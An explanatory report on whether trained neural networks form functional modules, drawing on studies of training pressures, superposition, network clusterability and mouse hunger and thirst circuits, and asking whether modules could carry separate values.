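# Modularity in trained neural networks, and whether modules could carry separate values

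## What a module is, and how brains keep drives apart

A module is a part of a system whose components interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest, or a part whose removal damages only one function. Engineers build modules on purpose, so that a car's brakes still work when its radio fails. Nobody assigns jobs to the regions of an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind present-day AI systems. Training adjusts all of the network's numbers together to lower one measure of error. Researchers have nevertheless found parts of trained networks that behave, to some degree, like modules.

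Separate groups of cells in a mouse's brain signal hunger and thirst, and each group can push the animal toward the matching reward, food or water. If a trained network also has parts, perhaps those parts could carry different values. To judge that, we need to know what counts as a part and how separate the mouse's drives are.

### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defines a layer as the map x → σ(Wx + b), which multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W, adds a second list b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result. Each entry is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activity. The numbers in W and b are the network's weights, or parameters. A large entry in W means a strong connection between two neurons.

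The loss L is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent lowers L in small steps, changing each weight w to w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size and the derivative measures how that weight affects the loss. Every weight's update uses the same L.

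In a dense network, every parameter takes part in processing every input, so a weight updated to improve the network's French is also used when the network does arithmetic. The update rule does not reserve any weight for one job. Different jobs come to depend on different weights only if that separation lowers the loss, or if the data, the architecture or the course of training favours it.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token's position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes each layer as making two additions to that vector. First, an attention module, made of several attention heads, brings in information from other positions. Then a multilayer perceptron, a small network of the kind just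 described, transforms each position by itself. The vector after any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything added so far. This running total is called the residual stream. Any component can read what any earlier one added to it, so the transformer's division into components does not settle where its functions lie.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single multilayer perceptron with many smaller subnetworks called experts. A small learned router scores the experts and sends each token to only a few of them.

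### Structure without function, and the reverse

Suppose a restaurant has two kitchens, joined by a narrow door, and both teams cook the whole menu. The layout is modular but the work is not, so closing one kitchen slows every dish. Suppose instead that all the cooks share one bench and one of them makes all the desserts. The floor plan shows no division, but when that cook is ill, only the desserts are missing.

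A network has structural modularity when weights are strong within groups of neurons and weak between them. It has functional modularity when damage to one part impairs one function and spares others. Below, "module" without an adjective means the functional kind.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a network with two groups of 25 neurons. Each group was densely connected internally, and a fraction p of the possible connections linked the two groups. Each group received its own image of a handwritten digit. To solve the task, a group had to recognise its own digit and needed one more piece of information from the other group, roughly whether the two digits were both odd or both even. The task therefore split naturally into two halves that needed to exchange little information.

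Q, a standard score for structural modularity, compares how clustered the connections are with what chance would produce. In this network, Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), where p is the fraction of possible cross-connections that are present, so Q reaches its maximum of 0.5 when there are none. Béna and Goodman then measured specialisation in three ways: by training a separate reader to extract each digit from each group, by silencing a group, and by correlating a group's activity with each digit. Even above Q = 0.4, where fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections are present, the groups specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only close to the maximum. The result shows that a clear boundary in the wiring does not guarantee a division of labour, but a toy network on a toy task provides little evidence of how often large models behave the same way.

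### Double dissociation

To show that a function belongs to a particular part of the brain, neuropsychologists usually look for a double dissociation in patients with brain injuries. Damage to part A impairs function 1 but not function 2, and damage to part B does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook case of patients with lesions in Broca's area, who have trouble producing speech, and patients with lesions in Wernicke's area, who have trouble understanding it.

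If damage to one brain region impairs speech production but not comprehension, production might simply be the harder task, and so the first to fail after any damage. A second injury that impairs comprehension but not production rules out that explanation. In artificial networks, the counterpart of a lesion is ablation, which means switching off a part, usually by setting its activity to zero, and seeing what stops working.

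Recording activity is easier than damaging parts of a system, so researchers often look for selectivity, meaning neurons that respond more to one function than to another. But a neuron can respond to a function without helping to perform it. Béna and Goodman illustrate this with a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson. A car's speedometer follows the car's speed closely, but unplugging it doesn't slow the car, and studying it would explain very little about what moves the car. Levine makes the same point about probes, which are simple readers trained to predict some property from a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Showing that the network uses it requires an intervention, for example overwriting that piece of activity with its value from another input and checking whether the behaviour changes.

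Testing single neurons for selectivity can also miss modules that exist. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have confused the claim that single neurons are not specialised with the claim that the computation is not modular. Suppose a network needs a quantity a for one task and b for another, and stores them in two neurons as a + b and a − b. Both neurons respond to both tasks, and silencing either one damages both tasks. But subtracting the average of the two neurons from each leaves b and −b, which removes a and keeps b intact. The two functions occupy separate directions in the network's activity, and neither direction lines up with a single neuron. A set of such directions spans a subspace, which can be ablated just as a group of neurons can.

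Saha and colleagues call double dissociation the gold standard, but others question how much it proves. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* reports the old objection that the method presupposes the modularity it is supposed to reveal. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites earlier work in which double dissociations appeared in distributed networks that had no separable components in any strong sense. Béna and Goodman add that single-lesion experiments can give biased results, including double dissociations. These objections concern what one can infer about the underlying machinery, and they don't overturn the finding that one function can be removed without the other. For many purposes, including the question of separate values, that finding is most of what one wants to know. Dissociation also comes in degrees. If an ablation reduces performance by 60% on the target function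 and 5% on the spared one, someone has to decide whether that counts as a module.

### Superposition

Whether a part can be cut out cleanly also depends on how tightly the network packs its information. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed this in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features were often active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

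The drawback is interference. Levine works out the pentagon case, in which neighbouring directions are 72° apart. When features 1 and 2 are both active, reading off feature 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 is the cosine of 72°. Such errors are tolerable as long as few features are active at once. They shrink in higher dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and a large model's layers have thousands of dimensions.

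Overlap makes it hard to remove one function and spare the rest. Erasing feature 1's direction from the pentagon collapses the plane to a line, on which features 2 and 3 point the same way and become hard to tell apart. With thousands of dimensions, the damage to any one neighbour should be far milder, but there are many more neighbours.

Superposition is easy to confuse with the simpler case of two neurons that respond to a + b and a − b. Each of those neurons also responds to unrelated features, which is called polysemanticity, but two features in two dimensions don't overlap at all if one picks the right directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, therefore defines superposition by the directions of the features rather than the behaviour of neurons. Barez and colleagues write that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, since polysemantic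 neurons can arise without it.

### Hunger and thirst in the mouse

Brains face a version of the same packing problem, yet they have groups of cells with very specific jobs. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, contains AgRP neurons, named after a protein they make. These neurons respond to hormones that reflect the body's energy stores, and stimulating them makes a well-fed mouse eat. The neighbouring lateral hypothalamus contains neurons with receptors for leptin, a hormone that fat tissue secretes. Stimulating these neurons can also make mice eat, which raises the question of why there are two sets.

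Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, proposed that AgRP neurons track need and the leptin-receptor neurons track motivation. They defined need as the present food deficit plus the change the animal expects. Motivation starts to build up from need once the animal has access to food, and some of it leaks away all the time:

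M(t) = ∫ [a · N(t) − leak] dt

Here N is need and a is a scaling factor. The animal eats when M passes a threshold. Need and motivation usually rise and fall together, so Kim and colleagues looked for moments when the two should change differently. When a fasted mouse touches food, need should fall, because a meal is now certain, while motivation should rise. AgRP activity fell and leptin-receptor activity rose. When the experimenter shut the mouse away from the food, AgRP activity rose and leptin-receptor activity stayed level. Both results matched the model's predictions.

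Those recordings show only correlation, and they come from only four or five mice per group. Kim and colleagues also used light to switch on one population or the other for ten seconds (optogenetics) in mice that had eaten freely. When they stimulated AgRP neurons, the mice kept eating after the light went off, as expected if built-up motivation takes time to fade. Mice whose leptin-receptor neurons were stimulated stopped eating when the light went off. Kim and colleagues warn that such stimulation may push neurons outside their natural range of activity.

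The label "motivation to eat" may also be too narrow for the leptin-receptor cells. Korotkova (2026), in *Balancing acts*, a review of the lateral hypothalamus, reports that activating these cells reduces anxiety and promotes contact with the opposite sex. Activation has little effect on eating in sated mice in a familiar place, and it reduces eating in moderately hungry mice, which fits poorly with Kim and colleagues' account. In her view, overlapping populations in this region take part in several kinds of behaviour and do not fit the idea of one module per behaviour.

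Thirst has its own detectors. Some are in the subfornical organ, another small structure, where neurons respond to rising salt concentration. Thirst and hunger are only partly separate further along the pathway. *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* (Fermani, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested four genetically marked groups of neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation. Stimulating one group made mice drink but not eat, and inhibiting it made thirsty mice drink less. A second group promoted both drinking and eating. None of the four drove eating without drinking, so the study found only half of a double dissociation.

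In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when mice are hungry and thirsty at the same time. Each mouse's head was held still in front of two equally reachable spouts, one giving liquid food and the other water. An odour signalled that a reward was available, and the direction of the first lick determined which one the mouse received. A session ran for hundreds of trials, until the mouse had had enough food and water.

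The mouse stayed with one reward for a long run and then abruptly switched, rather than serving the greater need until the two were level and then alternating. When the needs were roughly balanced, it had a more than 90% chance of repeating its last choice. Thirstier mice chose water more often, but the previous choice predicted the next one better than the size of either need did.

Richman and colleagues recorded from many hundreds of neurons at a time, using four probes that ran through the cortex, the hypothalamus, the midbrain and other regions. In the second before each odour, when the mouse could not yet know that a choice was coming, about 20% of the neurons already carried information about which reward it would take. These neurons were spread across many regions, and most also responded to other features of the task. The combined activity of all the recorded neurons predicted the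 coming choice well.

To explain this, Richman and colleagues modelled the brain's state as a ball moving on a landscape with one well for food and one for water. Greater thirst deepens the water well. The ball drifts downhill, but noise also jostles it, so it stays in one well for a while and then hops to the other. In this model, need changes the odds of a choice but never dictates it directly. A stimulation experiment was consistent with the model. When the researchers activated the salt-sensing thirst neurons in hungry mice, the mice switched to water in some episodes and kept eating in others. When they switched, the preference lasted at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended. Only two mice took part in that test. No single region appeared to control the switching, although the probes sampled a small fraction of the brain and could have missed one that does.

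Other work also finds separate signals feeding a shared system. The dopamine system handles rewards of all kinds, and Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) report in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* that AgRP neurons strengthen its response to food and weaken its response to other rewards. Hunger and thirst, then, are separate at the sensors and increasingly mixed on the way to action. If we expected a neural network to keep its values in completely separate modules, we would be expecting more separation than the mouse brain has.

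### Three tests for a part that carries a value

Evolution specified the mouse's drives separately. Before the animal has eaten or drunk anything, its genome encodes distinct cell types with their own receptors, one responsive to salt and another to the hormones of energy balance. A trained network has no such built-in separation, because it starts from random numbers and a single loss shapes every weight. This raises the question of whether parts that carry different values could still form. Such a part, called a value fragment here, would rank outcomes by one concern and push choice accordingly, while other parts did the same for other concerns. Shard theory, a conjecture about how learning agents acquire values, describes those values as made of similar pieces.

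Many things inside a network could be mistaken for a value fragment, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence of one. The three working tests below are proposed in this report, not taken from the works named above.

*It can be removed selectively.* Ablating the part should weaken the pursuit of one concern and leave the other concerns and general ability largely intact. The best evidence would be a double dissociation between two such parts. Complete separation should not be expected, since even AgRP neurons reduce the response to rewards other than food.

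*It ranks outcomes.* A network can represent food without preferring it. To count as carrying a value, the part must make the agent prefer some outcomes to others. One can test this by changing the part's activity while keeping the facts the same. If the agent gives the same answers about what is on offer but its order of preference changes, the part ranks outcomes. The fed mouse that starts eating when its AgRP neurons are stimulated meets this standard fairly well, since the food in front of it has not changed.

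*It moves choice across different situations.* A reflex tied to one cue can look like a preference until someone changes the cue. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* (Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues, 2019) gives an idea of what meeting this criterion looks like. The researchers stimulated AgRP neurons in fed male mice with food available and another mouse in the cage. With a female there, the males spent less time mating and more time eating. With a male intruder, intense hunger reduced their aggression. The same drive shifted different kinds of behaviour in ways that made sense for getting food. When there was no food, the stimulated males mated about as much as unstimulated ones. Anyone who had tested only without food would have concluded that the neurons had no influence on choice, so the test situations must include some in which the concern is at stake.

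## What pushes training toward or away from modules

The loss alone usually doesn't push a network toward developing separate parts, because a network that mixes two jobs across all its neurons can make as few errors as one that keeps them apart.

### Why the loss leaves the choice open

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no nonlinear function. Its task is to copy each input to the matching output. In the separated solution each input has a hidden neuron to itself, so both weight matrices are the identity (semicolons separate the rows):

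W₁ = W₂ = [1, 0; 0, 1]

Another solution rotates the hidden layer by 45° and then rotates it back:

W₁ = [0.71, −0.71; 0.71, 0.71], W₂ = [0.71, 0.71; −0.71, 0.71]

W₂W₁ is the identity in both networks, so both have zero loss. Silencing the first hidden neuron removes only output 1 in the separated network, but in the rotated network it turns both outputs into the average of the two inputs.

Training usually adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. The most common one, called weight decay or an L2 penalty, grows with the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 per layer in both networks, so weight decay favors neither. The L1 or Lasso penalty grows with the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which for the first layer is 2 in the separated network and 4 × 0.707, or about 2.83, in the rotated one. Rotations by other angles also solve the task. For an angle θ, the sum is 2(|cos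 θ| + |sin θ|), which is lowest at multiples of 90°, where each hidden neuron depends on a single input. Every other angle gives a mixed network, so without a penalty like L1, training from a random start will almost always end in one.

The two jobs still use separate directions of the rotated network's activity, like the pair of neurons that store a + b and a − b. The pressures described below therefore mostly affect whether modules align with particular neurons and connections. A network trained without these pressures could still have modules that are subspaces.

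### Charging for connections

Wiring in brains takes up space, uses energy and delays signals. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether pressure to limit wiring is enough by itself to produce modules. The experiments used simulated evolution rather than gradient descent, so networks that did better left more copies of themselves, with random changes to the connections. Each network took input from an eight-pixel "retina" and had to detect whether the left and right halves both contained an object. In one condition, selection depended only on accuracy. In the other, it also favoured a low sum of squared connection lengths, but only a quarter of the time.

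After 25,000 generations, Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. When Clune and colleagues divided each network at its most natural boundary, the left and right pixels were in different parts in 56% of the runs with a cost and in none of the runs without one. In 39% of the runs with a cost, they found a pair of neurons whose outputs perfectly matched the answers to the left and right sub-questions.

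To see why selecting for accuracy had not been enough to produce modules, they searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Perfectly accurate networks turned up across the whole range, so selection for accuracy alone did not favor modular ones. The lowest-cost perfect networks, however, were modular, because information from the two sides has to meet only once, at the end, and any earlier connection between them adds unnecessary cost. The modular networks also adapted faster. When the question changed from "both sides" to "either side", they took a median of 3 generations to solve it, compared with 65 for the networks evolved without a connection cost.

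Q rose even on a task that required combining information from all the pixels, though less than on the separable task. Some of the increase is therefore a by-product of sparse wiring, so the left–right split is better evidence of a division of labour than the rise in Q.

Gradient descent can include a similar cost. *Growing Brains* (2023) gave every neuron a position in space, added the length of its connections to the loss, and swapped neurons when that shortened the wiring. In recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at every time step, this gave better results than a plain L1 penalty. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied a connection cost to agents trained by reward to move through simulated environments. As the weight on the cost increased, separate modules appeared for horizontal and vertical movement. Increasing it further made the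 networks discard more of their input until only information about the goal remained, and at some point the reward collapsed.

### Goals that change but share parts

Another proposal is that modules form when the environment keeps recombining the same sub-problems. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier simulations of evolving logic circuits. The circuits had to compute (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. When this goal stayed constant, evolution typically found a compact 10-gate circuit with no clear parts. When the AND changed to OR and back every 20 generations, it found 11-gate circuits with one module for each XOR and a third for the final step. These circuits need only a little rewiring after each change. Goals that varied without sharing sub-problems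 usually produced no modules.

The solvable model replaces the circuit with a single 2 × 2 matrix A that turns an input directly into an output. Suppose the goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). Any matrix whose rows each sum to 1 will do. With a penalty on the sum of the squared entries, the best choice is the matrix with ½ in every position, which has a sum of 1, compared with 2 for the identity matrix. The penalty therefore favours mixing. If the goal alternates with a second one, turning (1, −1) into (1, −1), the system moves to the identity matrix, the only matrix that meets both goals. If the alternation stops, the system drifts back to a mixed matrix.

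Alternating very quickly between goals has the same effect in this model as pursuing both at once, which is roughly what happens when a training batch contains many kinds of example. But varied examples determine only the overall mapping from input to output. Once there is a hidden layer, the network rotated by 45° meets both goals as well as the separated one does. Varied data may therefore need to be combined with another pressure to produce modules. Clune and colleagues found higher modularity when they combined changing goals with a connection cost than when they used either alone.

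There is also some direct evidence from trained networks. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* found that recurrent networks became more modular when they learned several tasks, or learned incrementally, than when they learned one. Results from simulated evolution need more caution because they also depend on how the weights change. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) found that mutations that add random numbers to the connections lead to modularity only in special situations. Gradient descent also changes weights by addition, though its steps are not random.

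### Penalties on absolute weights

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested the L1 penalty on a network that had to learn five calculations at once. Given two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, the network had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). All five tasks shared three hidden layers of 300 neurons, and each task had its own block of outputs.

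After training, Shi and colleagues silenced each weight in turn and recorded how much each of the five answers changed. They used these changes to calculate a score M for each layer, which is 0 if the important weights matter equally to all five tasks and 1 if each matters to only one. M measures how specialised the weights' effects are, not whether the weights form clusters.

Without the penalty, the median M over 30 runs was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the first, second and third layers after 5,000 passes through the training data. With a penalty of strength 1, the second and third layers reached 0.440 and 0.481. With strength 5, M in the third layer rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes to 0.883 after 5,000. With strength 10, it rose from 0.731 to 0.874 over the same period, so doubling the penalty did not raise the final score. The second layer levelled off at intermediate values, and the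 first stayed comparatively unspecialised. An L2 penalty gave lower scores than L1 in the deeper layers, as the rotation example would suggest.

The L1 penalty grows with every nonzero weight, however small, so a connection survives only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers extract features that several tasks need, which leaves little to separate into modules. Later layers are closer to the five blocks of outputs, where a connection is more likely to help only one task.

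They then silenced every weight except those that mattered for one task and measured how well the remaining network performed. It did well on that task and worse on the others, though the gap could be modest. In a related experiment at strength 5, which gave one task five times the usual weight in the loss, a module's accuracy on its own task exceeded its average on the other four by about 0.16 to 0.19 in the most selective conditions, on a scale where 1 is the full network's accuracy. Guessing gets many binary digits right, which limits the gap, but the modules are still less separate than an M of 0.88 might suggest. Giving a task more weight in the loss also did not simply enlarge its module at the expense of the others.

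The modules could also be reused without retraining. Shi and colleagues computed a(a + b) by feeding the addition module's output into the multiplication module. At strengths 5 and 10, the combination did at least as well as the full network.

### Noise that grows with activity

Many biological neurons become more variable as they fire faster. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) added noise of this kind while training a network with four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and four outputs. Each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. The noise added to a neuron with activity h had variance σ²|h|^α. With α = 0 the noise is additive, so its size does not depend on activity. With α = 1 it behaves like Poisson noise, and with α = 2 it is multiplicative, so doubling the activity doubles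 the noise's typical size.

Qian and colleagues then grouped the neurons by their inputs. Four clear groups appeared with Poisson and multiplicative noise. The connections stayed mixed with additive noise or no noise.

Their mathematics explains the difference. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the expected squared error by

ΔL = σ² Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² |hⱼ|^α

where hⱼ is the activity of hidden neuron j and ‖wⱼ‖² is the sum of its squared outgoing weights. When α = 0 the activity drops out, and what remains is the ordinary L2 penalty, which does not change when the hidden layer rotates. Additive noise therefore amounts to weight decay.

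When α is above 0, the noise penalty depends on which neurons are active. Suppose one input to the copying network is 1 and the other is 0. In the separated network, one hidden neuron has activity 1, and the penalty from Poisson noise is σ². In the rotated network, both hidden neurons have activity 0.71 in absolute value, and the penalty is 1.41σ². With multiplicative noise the two penalties are equal again, which fits another finding by Qian and colleagues, that multiplicative noise did not separate a purely linear network.

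They argue that mixing causes a further problem in nonlinear networks. An output that should depend only on input 1 can rely on neurons that also respond to input 2, as long as the unwanted effects cancel. Noise disturbs this cancellation, so input 2 then affects the output.

Next they removed the noise and added its effect directly to the loss as a penalty. The penalty multiplies each neuron's squared activity by the squared norm of its outgoing weights and sums over all neurons. The four groups appeared again. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules, but it left some neurons permanently inactive. Including the outgoing weights largely avoids this, because a neuron with weak outgoing connections adds almost nothing to the penalty when it is active, so it can come back into use.

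In one experiment, the network had to compute four separate functions and then blend two of the results. It kept all four streams apart until the last layer, where it blended the two. The mouse's hunger and thirst signals mix more gradually.

Stronger noise gave clearer modules but less accurate answers. The number of examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a flexible network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input makes no difference, and such examples become rarer as the number of inputs rises.

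Qian and colleagues disagree with Shi and colleagues about L1. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, it produced sparse connections that did not form modules. The results may conflict partly because the two groups measured modularity differently. Qian and colleagues looked for groups of neurons with similar inputs, and in their deeper network L1 removed so many connections that this measure became unstable. Shi and colleagues asked which tasks each weight affected, and a sparse network can score well on that measure without containing any such groups.

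### Fixed signs, independence and competition

Artificial neurons normally have both positive and negative outgoing weights. Most biological neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit them all, which is known as Dale's principle. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, imposed this rule but let training determine each neuron's sign. They built the recurrent weights as W = ReLU(W₀)D, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and D holds one sign per neuron. About half of the connections therefore start at zero, which probably contributes to the sparse wiring that emerged.

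On a set of 20 cognitive tasks, the network was as accurate as an unconstrained one and had the highest structural modularity of all the networks compared. On a simpler task, choosing the stronger of two noisy signals, it developed one group of neurons for each option. Connections within a group were mainly excitatory and those between groups mainly inhibitory, so activity in one group tended to suppress the other. The unconstrained network did not develop this pattern.

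A more direct method is to penalise shared information between two groups of neurons. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, divided a recurrent network of 40 neurons into halves and trained it to remember two independent bits. A second network estimated how much information the two halves shared, and the main network's loss included that estimate. Every run learned the task, with or without the penalty. Networks with the penalty averaged 0.62 on a 0-to-1 index of how differently the two halves correlate with the two outputs, compared with 0.07 for networks without it.

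The activity separated early in training, and the weights followed more slowly. In 10 of the 20 runs, the recurrent weights never formed clear modules. In one of these, one half performed nearly all of the task while the other produced mostly noise, which satisfies the penalty just as well.

Tomoda and colleagues also found that weight decay increased structural modularity in a second task, separating two mixed signals. The average was 0.088 with weight decay and 0.013 without it, while the separation in activity was about the same. Weight decay does not push training toward either of the two copying networks, but once some other pressure has made the halves independent, it can shrink the connections between them that are no longer useful.

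Groups of neurons can also compete for inputs. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divided a network's 512-neuron layers into 4, 8 or 16 modules with no assigned roles. In each layer, only the module that responded most strongly to an image stayed on and learned from the classification error. A module that happened to respond strongly to dogs would then train on more dog images and get better at recognising them. On its own, this process can end with one module handling every image, so two extra loss terms favoured a confident choice of module for each image and balanced use of the modules overall.

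On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance, although the terms governing the competition did not use the labels. By contrast, Rossigneux and Haroun report that a clusterability penalty, which concentrates weights inside chosen groups, lowers accuracy without giving the groups meaningful roles. They also trained a version in which all modules stayed on during training. Its modules also specialised, but they depended on each other and worked poorly one at a time.

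### What the training of large models includes

Large language models are normally trained with weight decay and on extremely varied data. Weight decay does not favour one rotation over another, and varied data determines what the network must compute but not which neurons compute it. Developers do not usually penalise wiring or absolute weights, or fix the signs of neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is a partial exception. It disturbs the network more when the neurons it switches off are more active, and Qian and colleagues found that switching off 5% of neurons at a time produced modular connections in their small network. Early transformers commonly used dropout, but many recent large models train without it.

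In mixture-of-experts models, the experts compete for tokens, and training usually encourages the model to use them evenly. Some variants also restrict each document to one pool of experts. Dense models mostly lack the best-supported pressures toward modules made of neurons. Qian and colleagues write that standard training of large networks tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular.

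Most positive results come from networks with tens or hundreds of neurons, on tasks that researchers designed to be separable. Béna and Goodman found that specialisation emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network had few resources. Limited resources may have a different effect in a network without built-in groups, where they can also push features into superposition.

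Values look less separable than most of these tasks, because an agent's concerns all affect the same choice, as hunger and thirst do in the mouse. The five calculations had five separate blocks of outputs, and the two remembered bits had an output each. The closest match among these experiments is the network that blended two of its results in the last layer. Those results stayed separate until then only because training penalised mixing.

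## Clusters of neurons in the weights of dense networks

One can search a trained network's weights for structural modules without running the network. Filan, Casper and colleagues did this in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) for image-recognition networks, most of them not trained to be modular. The weights often fell into clusters more clearly than would be expected by chance. Later work found that the separation is slight in absolute terms, and that even strongly separated clusters tend not to have distinct functions.

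A cluster here is any group of neurons that a clustering method picks out. It is a structural module if its connections to the rest of the network have little total weight, but the weights alone cannot show whether it is also a functional module.

### From weights to a score

Filan and colleagues first turn the network into a graph. Each neuron, including the inputs and outputs, becomes a node, and the link between two neurons in adjacent layers has a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them. This ignores the weight's sign, so an inhibitory connection links two neurons as strongly as an excitatory one of the same size. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes are channels, each holding the output of one filter.

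The score for a division into clusters X₁, …, X_k is the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W is the total strength of the links that leave the cluster. The volume, vol, is the sum of the link strengths at each of the cluster's neurons, so a link inside the cluster counts twice, once at each end. A lower n-cut means the clusters are better separated.

For example, a network might have inputs a and b, outputs c and d, and weights of 3 on a–c and b–d and 1 on a–d and b–c. The weights at each neuron add up to 4, so any pair of neurons has a volume of 8. If the clusters are {a, c} and {b, d}, the links between them have a total weight of 2, and the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. The clusters {a, d} and {b, c} cut both strong links and score 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5. If all four weights were equal, both divisions would score 1.0. Dividing by volume discourages lopsided clusters, such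 as neuron a alone against the other three, which scores 4/4 + 4/12, or about 1.33.

A network with a thousand neurons has too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. Let A be the table of link strengths and D the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total link strength. The algorithm computes eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian, I − D⁻¹A. Each eigenvector assigns every neuron a number, and its eigenvalue is small when strongly linked neurons get similar numbers. In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector assigns all four neurons the same number. The next is 0.5, and its eigenvector assigns +1 to a and c and −1 to b and d, which is the good division. To find k clusters, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, treats each neuron's k numbers as coordinates, and groups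 neurons that lie close together.

Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters in their main experiments. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of a cluster's link strength that crosses its boundary, which is 25% for the good division in the example. With 12 equal clusters and no structure, the share would be 11/12 and the n-cut would be 11. Their untrained multilayer perceptrons scored slightly lower, between 10.2 and 10.4, because even random weights make some groupings better than others, and the algorithm picks the best one.

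### Comparing a network with its own shuffles

A network can have a low n-cut because of the values of its weights, regardless of how they are arranged. If training leaves a few large weights and many near zero, even a random arrangement of them may split into clusters. Filan and colleagues therefore distinguish absolute clusterability, which is the n-cut itself, from relative clusterability, which compares the network with shuffled copies. They shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled copy, and repeat this 50 times. Each copy contains the same weights as the original, so if the original has a lower n-cut than all of them, the difference must come from how its weights are arranged.

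The four-neuron network is too small for this test. There are six ways to place two 3s and two 1s on its links. In two of them, the 3s share no neuron and the n-cut is 0.5. In the other four, both 3s meet at one neuron and the lowest possible n-cut is about 1.07. One shuffle in three therefore ties with the original. In a layer with tens of thousands of weights, chance variations average out and the shuffles all score nearly the same, so the test can detect very small differences between them and the original.

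### Which networks beat their shuffles

The simplest networks in the study were multilayer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Filan and colleagues measured each network before and after pruning, which deletes weights during further training until only 10% remain. They included pruning because penalising connections had produced modules in simulated evolution. Each row of the table gives averages over five networks.

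| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| No penalty, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

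Pruning lowered the n-cut in every condition except L1, and dropout widened the gap between the networks and their shuffled versions. In the most clusterable condition, dropout with pruning, about 70% of a cluster's link strength still crossed its boundary, compared with 77% in the shuffled versions. Networks trained on small pictures of clothing showed a similar pattern.

In the L1 rows, shuffling made the networks far more clusterable, which looks odd. This is probably because L1 and pruning leave only a few sizeable weights. Scattered at random, those weights form small fragments that are easy to separate, whereas training had concentrated them on neurons that were connected as one piece. This fits Qian and colleagues' finding that L1 produced sparse connections without modules. With L2, some networks had an n-cut near zero because a handful of neurons had become disconnected from the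 rest, so Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the score was clearly above zero.

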